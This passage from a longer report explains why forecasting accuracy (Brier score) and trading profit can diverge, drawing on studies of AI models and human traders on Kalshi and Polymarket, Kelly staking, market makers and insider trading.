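Platt scaling with a positive power also keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve a model's ranking of which events are more likely. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested a calibrator that learns from human forecasts, which improved both the ordering and the Brier score. Correcting Claude Opus 4.5's overconfidence on Nel's questions could have lowered its Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.207 at best. A much lower score would have required better information about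 the events.

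## Why can an accurate forecaster lose money and an inaccurate one make it?

Better calibration or resolution always improves a forecaster's Brier score, but it may not change its profit. If someone buys a single contract and holds it until the event resolves, their trade depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price.

Suppose a Yes contract costs $0.50 and the event has a true probability of 0.60. Anyone who buys Yes earns the true probability minus the price, or 10 cents, on average, and anyone who buys No loses 10 cents. Forecasters who say 0.51, 0.60 and 0.90 would all buy Yes, so they earn the same 10 cents. Their expected Brier scores are 0.248, 0.240 and 0.330. The price, treated as a forecast of 0.50, scores 0.250, so the forecaster who says 0.90 is much less accurate than the market and still makes money on average.

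Yang and colleagues use these numbers to show that the forecaster with the better score can earn the lower return. They compare a forecaster who says 0.90 with one who says 0.45. The second is closer to the true probability and has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625. But 0.45 is below the price, so this forecaster buys No and loses 10 cents on average.

Both of those forecasters are less accurate than the market. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can't be on the wrong side of a single contract. If the forecast p has a better expected Brier score than the market price q, then the true probability π is closer to p than to q, so π is on the same side of the price as p. To lose money on average, before fees and the bid-ask spread, such a forecaster has to bet on several contracts and put too much money on the wrong ones.

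### Betting the wrong amounts

Suppose six contracts cost $0.50 each. The first event has a true probability of 0.70, and the forecaster estimates 0.70. The other five each have a true probability of 0.45, and the forecaster estimates 0.52. The forecaster's expected Brier score, averaged over the six questions, is better than the market's by 0.0047, because its large advantage on the first question outweighs its small disadvantages on the other five. But if it buys one contract on each event, its expected gain is 20 cents on the first and its expected loss is 5 cents on each of the others, for an expected net loss of 5 cents.

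The forecaster's estimate differed from the first price by 20 points and from each of the others by 2 points. If it had bought ten contracts on the first event and one on each of the others, it would have made $1.75 on average.

Gu and colleagues found cases of this in forecasts that AI models had already made. Using the market prices at the time, they calculated what different staking rules would have returned. One rule gives every event the same budget and spends it all on the contract where the model disagrees most with the price. Claude Fable 5's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but this rule would have lost about 19% of the money staked. Buying contracts in proportion to p − q, with the same forecasts, would have returned 29%. Five sets of forecasts were more accurate than the market's, and four of them would have lost money under the largest-disagreement rule.

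That rule is tempting because the largest disagreement looks like the best opportunity. It may also be the model's largest mistake.

### Splitting the profit

Gu and colleagues worked out exactly how profit and score are related. The Brier score is the easiest case. Suppose the forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts at price q, where a negative number means buying No. Once the outcome x is known, the profit is 2(p − q)(x − q), and algebra splits it into two parts:

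2(p − q)(x − q) = [(q − x)² − (p − x)²] + (p − q)²

The term in square brackets is the market's Brier penalty minus the forecaster's, which is the forecaster's edge over the market on that question. The last term is the squared distance between the forecast and the price.

With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and π = 0.6, the forecaster buys 0.8 of a contract and earns an average of 10 cents per contract, for an expected profit of 0.08. Its edge is 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08 and the squared distance is 0.16, which add up to the same 0.08. The forecaster is less accurate than the market but still makes money on average, because the squared distance is larger than its accuracy deficit.

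The distance term has a simple meaning. The edge in square brackets also equals

2(p − q)(x − (p + q)/2)

which is the profit from buying the same contracts at a price halfway between q and p. A forecaster who says 0.90 would pay $0.70 per contract instead of $0.50, and 20 cents extra on 0.8 of a contract is 0.16. So this forecaster makes money whenever the true probability is above 0.50, but it beats the market's score only when the true probability is above 0.70. Between those two numbers, an inaccurate forecaster profits.

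The same split works for any strictly proper score. Each one comes from a curve G, and the reward for a forecast p is G(p) + (x − p)G′(p). The forecaster buys G′(p) − G′(q) contracts. Subtracting the score gap from the profit cancels every term that contains x:

[G′(p) − G′(q)](x − q) − (reward for p − reward for q) = G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)(q − p)

The right-hand side is the Bregman divergence, the cost of misreporting, with the price in place of the true probability. It is never negative. A real buyer also uses up the cheapest offers and has to pay more for later contracts, so the full result is

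profit = score gap + divergence from the price − cost of moving the price

If the cost of moving the price is no larger than the divergence, a forecaster who stakes this way expects a profit whenever it is more accurate than the market. Gu and colleagues also prove that no other staking rule has this guarantee, apart from changes of scale and other trivial adjustments. The guarantee matters for events with several possible winners, where the expected profit depends on the relative sizes of the bets. It adds little for a single yes-or-no contract, since any purchase on the right side has a positive expected profit.

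Disagreeing with the price isn't enough to make a profit. If the price is exactly right, the negative score gap cancels the positive divergence, so the expected profit is zero.

### Kelly staking

The divergence term disappears, and profit measures skill, in two situations. The first is when traders follow a staking rule that the engineer John Kelly published in 1956. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) describes the rule as betting the share of wealth that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. That share is (p − q)/(1 − q) on Yes if the forecast p is above the price q, and (q − p)/q on No if it is below. Traders who value each doubling of their wealth equally, like those in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's basic model, would choose these bets.

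If the forecaster bets a share f of its wealth on Yes, it buys f/q contracts for each dollar it owns. If the event happens, each dollar becomes 1 − f + f/q, which simplifies to p/q. If it doesn't, each dollar becomes 1 − f, or (1 − p)/(1 − q). The No bets give the same two results. So the logarithm of the growth in wealth is

ln p − ln q if the event happens

ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

On each bet, the natural log of a Kelly bettor's wealth changes by its log-score edge, which is the market's log score minus the forecaster's, both as losses. After many bets, its wealth is its starting wealth multiplied by e raised to its total edge. A forecaster that has turned $100 into $200 has a total edge of ln 2, or about 0.69.

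Here is what the earlier example looks like, with the price at $0.50 and the true probability at 0.60:

| Forecast | Share of the Kelly bet | Share of wealth bet | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it doesn't | Average log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Full | 20% | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | +0.020 |
| 0.90 | Full | 80% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | −0.291 |
| 0.90 | Half | 40% | × 1.4 | × 0.6 | −0.002 |
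| 0.90 | Quarter | 20% | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | +0.020 |

The forecaster who says 0.90 and makes full Kelly bets gains 16% per bet on average, because it bets on the right side of the price. But that average comes from a few very lucky runs. If both forecasters start with $100 and six of ten events happen, which is the most likely result, the one who says 0.90 ends with about $5 and the one who says 0.60 ends with $122.

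The bottom half of the table shows that a different staking rule can hide the difference between the forecasters. Many gamblers bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full Kelly amount on a weighted average of the forecast and the price. A quarter of 0.90 plus three quarters of 0.50 is 0.60, so the badly overconfident forecaster betting a quarter of the Kelly amount places the same bets as the perfect forecaster betting the full amount, and nobody could tell them apart from their accounts.

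The balance of a full Kelly account depends partly on luck, just as a log score does. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal money, held fixed beliefs, and bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. After 15 rounds, the event had happened ten times, and the richest bettors were those who believed the chance was about two thirds.

Gu and colleagues simulated Kelly staking on their archived forecasts. It would have wiped out Claude Fable 5's account and turned $100 into about $1,350 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Fable 5 had a slightly larger edge over the market. The researchers blame the rule's sensitivity to miscalibrated forecasts, which is a real weakness. But the formula in their appendix divides by 1 − q for both Yes and No bets, where q is the price of a Yes contract. If a Yes contract costs $0.95 and the model's forecast is 0.85, the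 formula gives a No bet of twice the account's value, which would require borrowing. The correct Kelly bet is 10.5% of the account, and correct Kelly bets never require borrowing. If the simulation used the formula as printed, its results are weak evidence about Kelly staking.

### Hanson's market maker

Money also measures skill in a market that charges forecasters for their own influence on the price. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, starts from an ordinary proper score and lets anyone replace the current forecast. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the market from q to p receives

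b × ln(p/q) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't

where b is a fixed number that sets the scale of the payments. This is the log-score edge again, in dollars.

The trader buys contracts from a program called an automated market maker, which raises the price with each sale. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) gives the formula for its prices. When the formula's liquidity parameter, b, is 100, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.90 takes about 220 contracts and costs $161, an average of 73 cents each. The trader gains $59 if the event happens and loses the $161 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.60, the trader loses $29 on average. A trader who stops at 0.60 buys about 41 contracts at an average of 55 cents each and makes $2 on average.

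The overconfident trader loses here because it keeps buying after the price has passed 0.60. In Gu and colleagues' formula, the cost of moving the price exactly cancels the divergence, leaving only the score gap.

This design needs a sponsor because traders as a group can take money from the market maker. A market on one yes-or-no question that opens at 0.50 with b at 100 can cost its sponsor up to $69. Hanson regards this as the price of the information. The subsidy lets an informed trader expect a profit without finding anyone willing to take the other side.

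### What order books change

Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket works this way, although some papers say they do. Both match buyers and sellers through an order book. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched, which may explain the confusion. An automated market maker needs money in advance for every question, which is impractical for thousands of questions at once. Traders who post offers on an order book can also change their prices as news arrives.

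On an order book, someone who buys a few contracts pays the posted price and hardly moves it. The forecaster who says 0.90 can buy at about $0.50 and keep most of the divergence. So on today's large exchanges, a forecaster can profit even when their forecast is worse than the price.

Order books also make it harder to say what the market's forecast is. Gu and colleagues give the example of a contract on whether the American football player Kirk Cousins, whose team was releasing him, would stay with Atlanta or retire. Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance at 3%. Yes cost 78 cents, so Gu and colleagues count a disagreement of 75 points and size the bet accordingly. But No cost 83 cents, so the best bid for Yes was only about 17 cents. Measured against that bid, the disagreement was 14 points, and with their own method for markets with a spread, they would have bought less than a fifth as many contracts.

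Cousins signed elsewhere, so a market credited with a forecast of 0.78 gets a Brier penalty of 0.61 on that question. The midpoint between the bid and the asking price, 0.475, gets 0.23. If the bid and asking prices are this far apart on many contracts, a careless choice of price can make a model seem to have an edge.

### Scores and returns in Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues compared scores with returns in Prophet Arena on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them sports events. They tested 23 models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately, and calculated returns from hypothetical $1 bets on every market. The returns include the original dollar, so 1 means breaking even.

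| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank by Brier score | Return per $1 | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 | 6 |
| Market | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 | 14 |

Every model lost money, including GPT-5, whose Brier score was slightly better than the market's. DeepSeek-R1 had by far the worst Brier score, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 to every question, yet it lost less than Grok 4, whose score almost matched the market's. Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between score and return is only about 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

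One reason is the $1 stake, which buys 20 contracts at 5 cents but barely more than one at 95 cents, so a few longshots can decide a model's return. This makes the returns uncertain. Claude Opus 4.1's return of 0.982 has a margin of error of 0.093, and GPT-4o's margin is 0.104, so neither is clearly ahead of GPT-5. When Yang and colleagues divided the average gain or loss by how much the results varied, as investors often do, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from first place to 14th.

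The market's own return of 0.899 is, apart from rounding, the result of buying Yes on everything. A forecaster who agrees with the market price has no reason to bet, but the rule that Yang and colleagues give treats Yes and No as equally good for such a forecaster and breaks ties in favor of Yes. The return therefore gives a rough idea of how much an uninformed bettor would lose with these stakes.

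### Simulated bets on 94,453 forecasts

Gu and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, using 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events. One author works at Kalshi. They count 18 models, but some are the same model with different instructions, so 14 are distinct. Each had forecast at least 600 events. The simulation used the bid and asking prices at the time and assumed the bets didn't move them.

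This table shows some of the results when the number of contracts is proportional to p − q. The score gap and the divergence are in cents per dollar staked, so they add up to the return, except for rounding. The letters stand for different instructions.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
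| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (D) | −23.8 | +23.6 | −0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8% |

GPT-5.5 (B) was less accurate than the market but would still have made 16.8%, with a confidence interval from 2.3% to 33.3%. The same model with instructions D would have roughly broken even. Qwen 3.5+ had the worst Brier score relative to the market of all 18 sets of forecasts, but a higher return than nine of the others.

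All five sets of forecasts that beat the market were profitable. Of the 13 that didn't, five made money, though only GPT-5.5 (B)'s gain was clearly above zero. So accuracy led to profit here, provided the stakes followed the formula, but profit was much weaker evidence of accuracy. Even for the three most profitable models, more than half of the return came from the divergence.

Gu and colleagues also created four artificial forecasters that had the same Brier score on the same 27,516 markets but differed in how far their forecasts tended to be from the price. When all four were more accurate than the market by the same amount, their returns ranged from 38% to 49%. When all four were less accurate by that amount, their losses ranged from 30% to 77%. The forecaster that stayed closest to the price had the largest percentage gain and loss because it staked the least money, so the same score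 gap was a larger share of its stakes.

### Twenty-six days on Kalshi

In April and May 2026, Gu and colleagues let Gemini 3 trade $200 of real money on Kalshi for 26 days. Every two hours, it reviewed markets closing in 2 to 14 days, and a program placed orders based on the model's forecasts. Sellers accepted 236 of the 396 orders. The account finished with $360.67, a gain of 80.3% after $26.31 in fees.

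Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24.2%. If both percentages are shares of the original $200, those six trades together made about $112 of the $161 profit, and the other trades made about $48. The win rate was 50.9%, which is almost no guide to the result.

Some of the profit did come from forecasting more accurately than the crowd. One contract asked whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. The news was full of a recent order on treatments for mental illness, and Yes cost 66 cents. The model identified that order's signing date as 18 April, one day too early to count, and the program bought No at 37 cents. The president signed no executive orders that week, and trading on this contract made $19.23.

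Gu and colleagues attribute 72 of the 80 percentage points to the score gap and 8 to the divergence. The formula holds for every actual outcome, so a lucky trade raises the score gap along with the profit. The 72 points are therefore not strong evidence of accuracy. Gu and colleagues say the trial was too small to establish a reliable trading advantage and was meant to test whether the method could survive real spreads, fees and unfilled orders.

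### The case for profit

The best argument for judging forecasters by profit is that it rewards them only for being right where the crowd is wrong. A model can get an excellent Brier score by copying the market price or by answering questions that are nearly settled, but neither earns any money. Yang and colleagues make this point when they call the Brier score an absolute measure and the return a relative one. Zhang and colleagues argue that trading forces a model to act on its beliefs instead of stating probabilities with nothing at stake.

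Unlike a raw Brier score, profit is zero for a forecaster that copies the market price, but so is the edge over the market. The edge rises when the forecaster is closer to the outcome than the price was and falls when it is further away. It equals the profit from buying 2(p − q) contracts at a price halfway between the forecaster's probability p and the market's probability q. Because this formula fixes the size and price of each bet, the edge doesn't depend on a staking rule. Claude Fable 5's return was 29% under one staking rule and −19% under another, though its edge over the market was the same.

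Zhang and colleagues also prefer live trading because a backtest can leak answers or reward a strategy that happens to fit old data. These are good reasons to test models on events that haven't happened yet, but researchers can score live forecasts as easily as live trades.

The score gap can hide real information in a model's forecasts. GPT-5.5 (B) was less accurate than the market, yet its bets made money, so unless it was lucky, it must have leaned in the right direction more often than the prices implied. Its forecasts were too far from the price, and the split of the profit shows by how much. A mixture of about 26% GPT-5.5 (B)'s forecast and 74% market price would have had a better Brier score than the market on the same questions, by about 2 cents per dollar originally staked. A test can measure this kind of improvement without any betting, by choosing the weight on earlier questions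 and scoring the mixture on new ones.

Profit is still the right measure for someone who wants to hire a trader. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that finance requires measuring forecasts and investment returns separately. It cites the M6 competition, where entrants both forecast and invested, and the two results also diverged. The replay in *Beyond Forecasting* improved the results of a fixed set of forecasts by using better betting rules. Unlike a forecasting test, it measures the effect of those rules and not how much the forecaster contributed.

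A trading program's profit can depend more on how often it trades than on how accurately it forecasts. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which tests trading programs on replays of past markets, an agent using the small model GPT-4.1 nano placed 603 orders and lost $110.62. A program that traded at random lost less, mainly because it traded less.

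## Where do trading profits come from, if not from better forecasts?

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can work out every account's profit or loss instead of simulating bets. Ordinary traders there pick the winning side slightly more often than not and still lose money. The accounts that profit do so mostly by getting better prices, and a few seem to know the outcome in advance.

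### Direction and execution

Joshua Della Vedova's February 2026 paper, excerpted at length in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, covers 222 million trades. It splits each result into direction (whether the trader picked the winning side) and execution (how good a price the trader got). Retail traders, individuals trading for themselves, picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money overall. Automated traders, the only group to make money, picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million.

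Suppose a Yes contract costs 50 cents a week before the event and 85 cents a few days later, after news that makes the event more likely. If the event happens, both buyers were right, but the early buyer gains 50 cents and the late buyer gains 15. Over many such bets, an early buyer who is right 55% of the time gains an average of 5 cents per contract, while a late buyer who is right 80% of the time loses 5 cents. The automated traders bought more than eight days before the event resolved, on average, and casual traders about three days before. Della Vedova attributes roughly 70% of the automated traders' advantage to this timing, and the rest to better order placement and to earning the bid-ask spread instead of paying it.

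Among human traders, how often someone picked the winner (direction) and how good their prices were (execution) shared less than 1% of their variance, which means a correlation weaker than 0.1. Knowing one therefore barely helps predict the other.

Buying early isn't profitable by itself, though. If both prices are fair, both buyers break even on average. The early buyer gains on average only if $0.50 was too low. That could happen because the buyer knew something the price didn't yet reflect, which is forecasting skill, or because an impatient seller accepted a low bid. A split based on who picked the winner counts both cases as execution, so some of the 70% could be forecasting skill.

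Della Vedova's best evidence against better forecasting as the source of profits is that no type of trader was right more often than prices implied. Someone who holds contracts until they resolve makes money only if the contracts pay out more often than the price paid implies. But the automated traders could have profited by selling before the events resolved, or by doing better on large trades than on small ones, since a win rate may count all trades equally.

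The definition of a bot is also loose. According to LeCompte (2026), in *Prediction Versus Execution*, Della Vedova counts an account as a bot if it makes more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total. A very active human could meet that threshold, and a program that loses its money after 200 trades may not. Leaving out such programs would make bots look more profitable than they are overall. The group has 73,935 accounts, so the $133 million averages about $1,800 each.

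Della Vedova also examined 14.1 million options contracts, which give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. Skill at picking the direction was separate from skill at execution there too, but more accurate traders also made more money. Options traders choose the set price and the date as well as the direction, so they have more ways to turn a good forecast into profit.

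### Resting orders

To get a better price, a trader often has to post an offer, called a resting order, and wait for someone to accept it. In the Kalshi order book described earlier, the highest bid for a Yes contract was 71 cents and the lowest asking price was 74. A buyer who wants the contract immediately pays 74 cents, while one who is willing to wait can bid 72. If the contract is worth 72.5 cents, the first buyer loses 1.5 cents on average and the second gains half a cent, even if they have the same forecast.

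The risk is that the order fills because the other side knows something. If bad news comes out and the patient buyer is slow to cancel, somebody will sell to them at 72 cents. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) measured this risk in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Informed trading moved prices more in narrow ("single-name") markets than in broad ones. Yet market makers, the traders who continually post offers to buy and sell, earned twice as much per contract in the narrow markets. Other traders there bought too much Yes in markets that mostly resolved to No, and what market makers earned from them more than covered what they lost to informed traders. A program that sells overpriced Yes contracts can earn this money without studying any of the events.

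*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) covers 738,393 trades over about 24 hours in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin markets, where people bet on whether the price will rise or fall. The regular market makers gained $45,300 and retail traders lost $66,700. Only about 9% of the market makers' profit came from buying and selling before the five minutes were up. The rest came from contract payouts, which complicates the idea that market makers profit mainly from the spread.

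That doesn't show that the market makers forecast Bitcoin better. Suppose a market maker buys a Yes contract at $0.49 from one impatient trader and a No contract at $0.49 from another. Exactly one of the contracts pays $1, so the market maker gains 2 cents whatever happens to Bitcoin's price. The whole gain comes from the spread, even though the market maker receives it at settlement.

### Who wins on Polymarket

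Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about execution in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, which analyzes 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Successful traders post offers that turn out to be well priced once the outcome is known, while unsuccessful traders accept other people's offers. The top 1% of profitable accounts took 76.5% of all gains.

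Press reports of this study give different figures. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reported that the top 1% of traders took 84% of the gains and that 70.8% of users lost money. Those numbers come from an earlier version of the paper, which covered 70 million trades up to October 2025, and the 1% is a share of the winners, not of all traders. The Edge Singapore's more recent figure is that about 69% of traders lost money. If 31% of accounts made a profit, the top 1% of them are about 0.3% of all accounts.

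In the earlier version, a trader who only posted offers was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one who only accepted them. The contracts that the top 2% of traders bought paid out 8 to 15 cents more, on average, than they cost. Because this is much more than a typical spread, Edelstein concludes that these traders are good at picking winners. But ranking accounts by results can put lucky traders at the top as well as skilled ones. Akey and colleagues found only modest persistence in performance from month to month, and warn that even this may reflect which accounts keep trading.

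About one losing trader in five would have made a profit without the cost of accepting other people's offers, according to *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), an essay summarising the current paper of the same title. In the team's published data, *Polymarket Users* (2026), the standard adjustment for this cost is half a cent per contract. That is 1% of the price of a 50-cent contract and 10% of the price of a 5-cent one. Removing such a small cost can turn many losers into winners because their losses are often small too. The Edge Singapore reports that almost half of the two million accounts active since early 2025 had made or lost less than $10.

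### Inside information

Some traders profit because they already know what will happen. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe an account that began buying Yes on an American strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke in February 2026. The market price implied a 17% chance, and the account made about $553,000. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, an American servicemember made more than $400,000 by using classified information about the planned capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. French authorities are investigating whether someone profited from weather contracts by using a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor, which would mean changing the outcome instead of predicting it.

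Mitts and Ofir searched more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for bets that were unusually large, well timed, one-sided and profitable. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs, with a win rate of 69.9% and about $143 million in abnormal profit. Part of the high win rate comes from selecting for profitable bets. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some of the bets may be coincidences or parts of larger strategies. They also think $143 million is an underestimate, because they left out sales and positions under $500.

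The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that longshots in military markets won 52% of the time, far too often for bets that should rarely pay out. But Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that inside information probably doesn't explain their profits. The two findings are compatible, since $143 million spread over 210,718 pairs is only about $680 per pair.

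Scoring forecasts instead of profits would not remove the effect of inside information. If the holder of the Iran account had forecast 0.95 when the price was $0.17, that forecast's Brier penalty would have been 0.0025, compared with 0.69 for the market. The insider has a better forecast, but this is not evidence of an ability to forecast anything else.

### An AI that became more accurate and earned less

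In *The Losing Winner* (2025), Jang, Kim and Zhang trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict whether Bitcoin's price would rise, fall or stay roughly flat the next day. The model received daily prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, which are statistics calculated from past prices. The researchers first trained it on past days labeled with the correct answer, then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, plus some credit for following the answer format.

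The trained model labelled days correctly significantly more often than the original model, but it earned less in simulated trading. *Beyond Forecasting* reports a return of −14.8% for the most accurate version.

Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignored how far the price moved. Suppose Bitcoin moves 0.5% on each of nine days and 8% on the tenth. A model that bets correctly on the nine quiet days and wrongly on the tenth is 90% accurate but loses about 4%. A model that bets correctly on the tenth day and on four of the quiet ones is only 50% accurate but gains about 7%. The second model would be better to trade with, but the first would receive the higher reward.

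The study never asked the model for a probability, so it shows a conflict between profit and accuracy, not between profit and a proper score. The result of a backtest on a single asset can depend on a handful of days, so the size of the loss matters less than the mismatch in the reward.

AI agents that trade shares can profit from a rising market, which yes-or-no contracts don't allow. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) splits each agent's returns into what it earned by simply holding shares (beta) and what it earned beyond that (alpha). No run had a significant alpha, and a simple rule that followed price trends made more than any agent. The agents chose the right kind of news but acted on it too late to profit, much like Della Vedova's retail traders. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, remembered the events of 2022 from its training but still didn't make money from them.

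### Trading on tomorrow's news

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a game that shows how much bet size matters. The investment firm showed AI models the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before its publication, with mentions of market moves removed. The models could then bet on or against American shares and government bonds, including with borrowed money. Each game started with $1 million and covered 15 days, one from each year between 2008 and 2022. When 120 people with financial training had played earlier for real money, they broke even on average and about one in six went bust.

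Elm Wealth told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor would, but all of them bet far too much for such an investor. On average, their base versions held positions in shares worth 7 to 12 times their wealth. The American stock market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000, and a move of that size in the wrong direction could have wiped out some of them.

Gemini's high-reasoning version was right 55.3% of the time and gained 8.3% on an average day, but lost 47% of its money over the game because percentage losses outweigh equal percentage gains. An account that gains 50% and then loses 50% has lost a quarter of its money. Wealth grows each day by roughly the average return minus half the variance of the returns. Gemini's returns had a standard deviation of 53.3%, so its growth was about 0.083 − 0.533²/2 = −0.06, a loss of about 6% a day.

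Elm Wealth then told the models to read the firm's book on how much to invest and had them play again. This table shows the results before and after. Grok had no high-reasoning version, so its first result is from the base model.

| Model | Bets right, before | Average share bet, before | Final wealth, before | Bets right, after | Average share bet, after | Final wealth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
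| Claude | 67.9% | 5.2 × wealth | $3.34m | 65.3% | 1.7 × wealth | $1.37m |
| ChatGPT | 62.6% | 6.1 × wealth | $2.76m | 61.5% | 1.1 × wealth | $1.20m |
| Grok | 48.8% | 11.9 × wealth | $0.97m | 46.8% | 2.2 × wealth | $1.12m |
| Gemini | 55.3% | 14.6 × wealth | $0.53m | 57.9% | 3.3 × wealth | $1.30m |

The models read the news about as well as before, but the differences in wealth nearly disappeared. Claude had six times as much money as Gemini before the book and only 5% more after it. Gemini moved from last place to second mainly because it made smaller bets. Grok was wrong more than half the time but still made a profit, because it gained more when it was right than it lost when it was wrong.

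The models may have remembered some of these days from training, which would inflate the share of bets they got right. Elm Wealth told them not to use market data and checked the reasoning of every model except Grok. But memory would not explain the effect of the book, because the days were the same before and after.

The replay in *Beyond Forecasting* shows a similar effect on Polymarket. Betting $10 on each of 58 archived forecasts would have lost 10.7%. Betting more on the forecasts that disagreed most with the price would have lost 55.5%, because some of the largest disagreements were confident mistakes. The system's rules rejected 16 of the bets. Betting $10 on each of the remaining 42 would have lost 4.7%, but with the system's usual stakes, based on a quarter of the Kelly amount, the same 42 bets would have gained 15.9%.

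The forecasts behind that gain were poor. Among the bets that had resolved, the full set of forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, and those the system kept scored 0.258. Forecasting 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, better than either. A reader who saw only the 15.9% gain could not tell that the forecasts were this poor. The gain itself may not last, since it comes from only 42 bets, some of them still unresolved and valued at current prices.

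### When profit and accuracy agree

Profit and accuracy sometimes rank forecasters in the same order. Crane and Strumpf tested this on the 2024 American elections, using Kalshi's prices as the market. For each day and contest, they calculated the return, before fees, from trusting another forecaster and buying one Kalshi contract on the side it favoured. The other forecasters were betting exchanges, bookmakers and statistical models based on polls.

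| Forecaster | Brier score, national race | Return, national race | Brier score, seven battleground states | Return, seven battleground states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | +73% | 0.167 | +49% |
| Betfair | 0.176 | +51% | 0.191 | −36% |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | +33% | 0.195 | −45% |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | n/a | 0.182 | n/a |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | −85% | n/a | n/a |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | −92% | n/a | n/a |
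| The Economist | 0.252 | −100% | 0.213 | −50% |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | −92% | 0.230 | −83% |

The rankings by accuracy and by profit match, apart from near-ties at the bottom of the national race. Every forecaster more accurate than Kalshi made money against it, and every less accurate one lost money. Sizing bets in proportion to how far a forecast was from Kalshi's price gave the same order.

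This is evidence that profit can track accuracy, but the two were very likely to agree in these contests because Donald Trump won the national race and all seven battleground states. Anyone who gave Trump a better chance than Kalshi did would have bought Trump contracts, made money and had a better Brier score. The Economist's return of −100% means that its followers would have bet on Kamala Harris every day. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged only 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's, but that was enough for a 73% return because it put the bets on the winning side.

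On any single contract, profit and Brier score always favor the same side. If the forecast is above the price and the event happens, the forecaster makes money and has a smaller Brier penalty than the market. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster loses money and has a larger penalty. The two measures can favor different sides only when wins and losses are added up. That is how the forecaster in the previous section, who said 0.90 for an event with a 60% chance, could make money on average and still be less accurate than the market.

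The rankings by accuracy and by profit matched less closely where the results were more mixed. Across all 56 state and district contests, the bookmakers had a better Brier score than FiveThirtyEight (0.047 against 0.053), but betting on the bookmakers' forecasts lost 13%, against 8% for FiveThirtyEight's. In 19 Senate races, FiveThirtyEight was slightly less accurate than Kalshi (0.094 against 0.090), yet betting on its forecasts would have made 5%. By the formula in the previous section, profit exceeds the score gap by the squared distance between forecast and price, so typical disagreements of a little over six points would be enough to make betting profitable despite FiveThirtyEight's slightly worse score.

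An exchange's rules can also let traders profit without better forecasts. Crane and Strumpf describe an earlier study of the 2020 election, in which someone who followed FiveThirtyEight would have profited against PredictIt's prices only on nearly certain contracts. The profit was available because PredictIt's fees and limits on each person's bets kept those prices below $1.

Profit and the Brier score should therefore rank forecasters in the same order when they all bet on the same questions at the same prices, buy in proportion to their disagreement with the price, and hold each contract until it resolves. Fees and spreads must also be small, and each forecaster's squared distances from the price must add up to about the same total, because otherwise a forecaster who strays further from the price can earn more than a more accurate one. AI agents that choose their own markets, stakes and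 selling times meet almost none of these conditions.

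## How many forecasts does it take to tell skill from luck?

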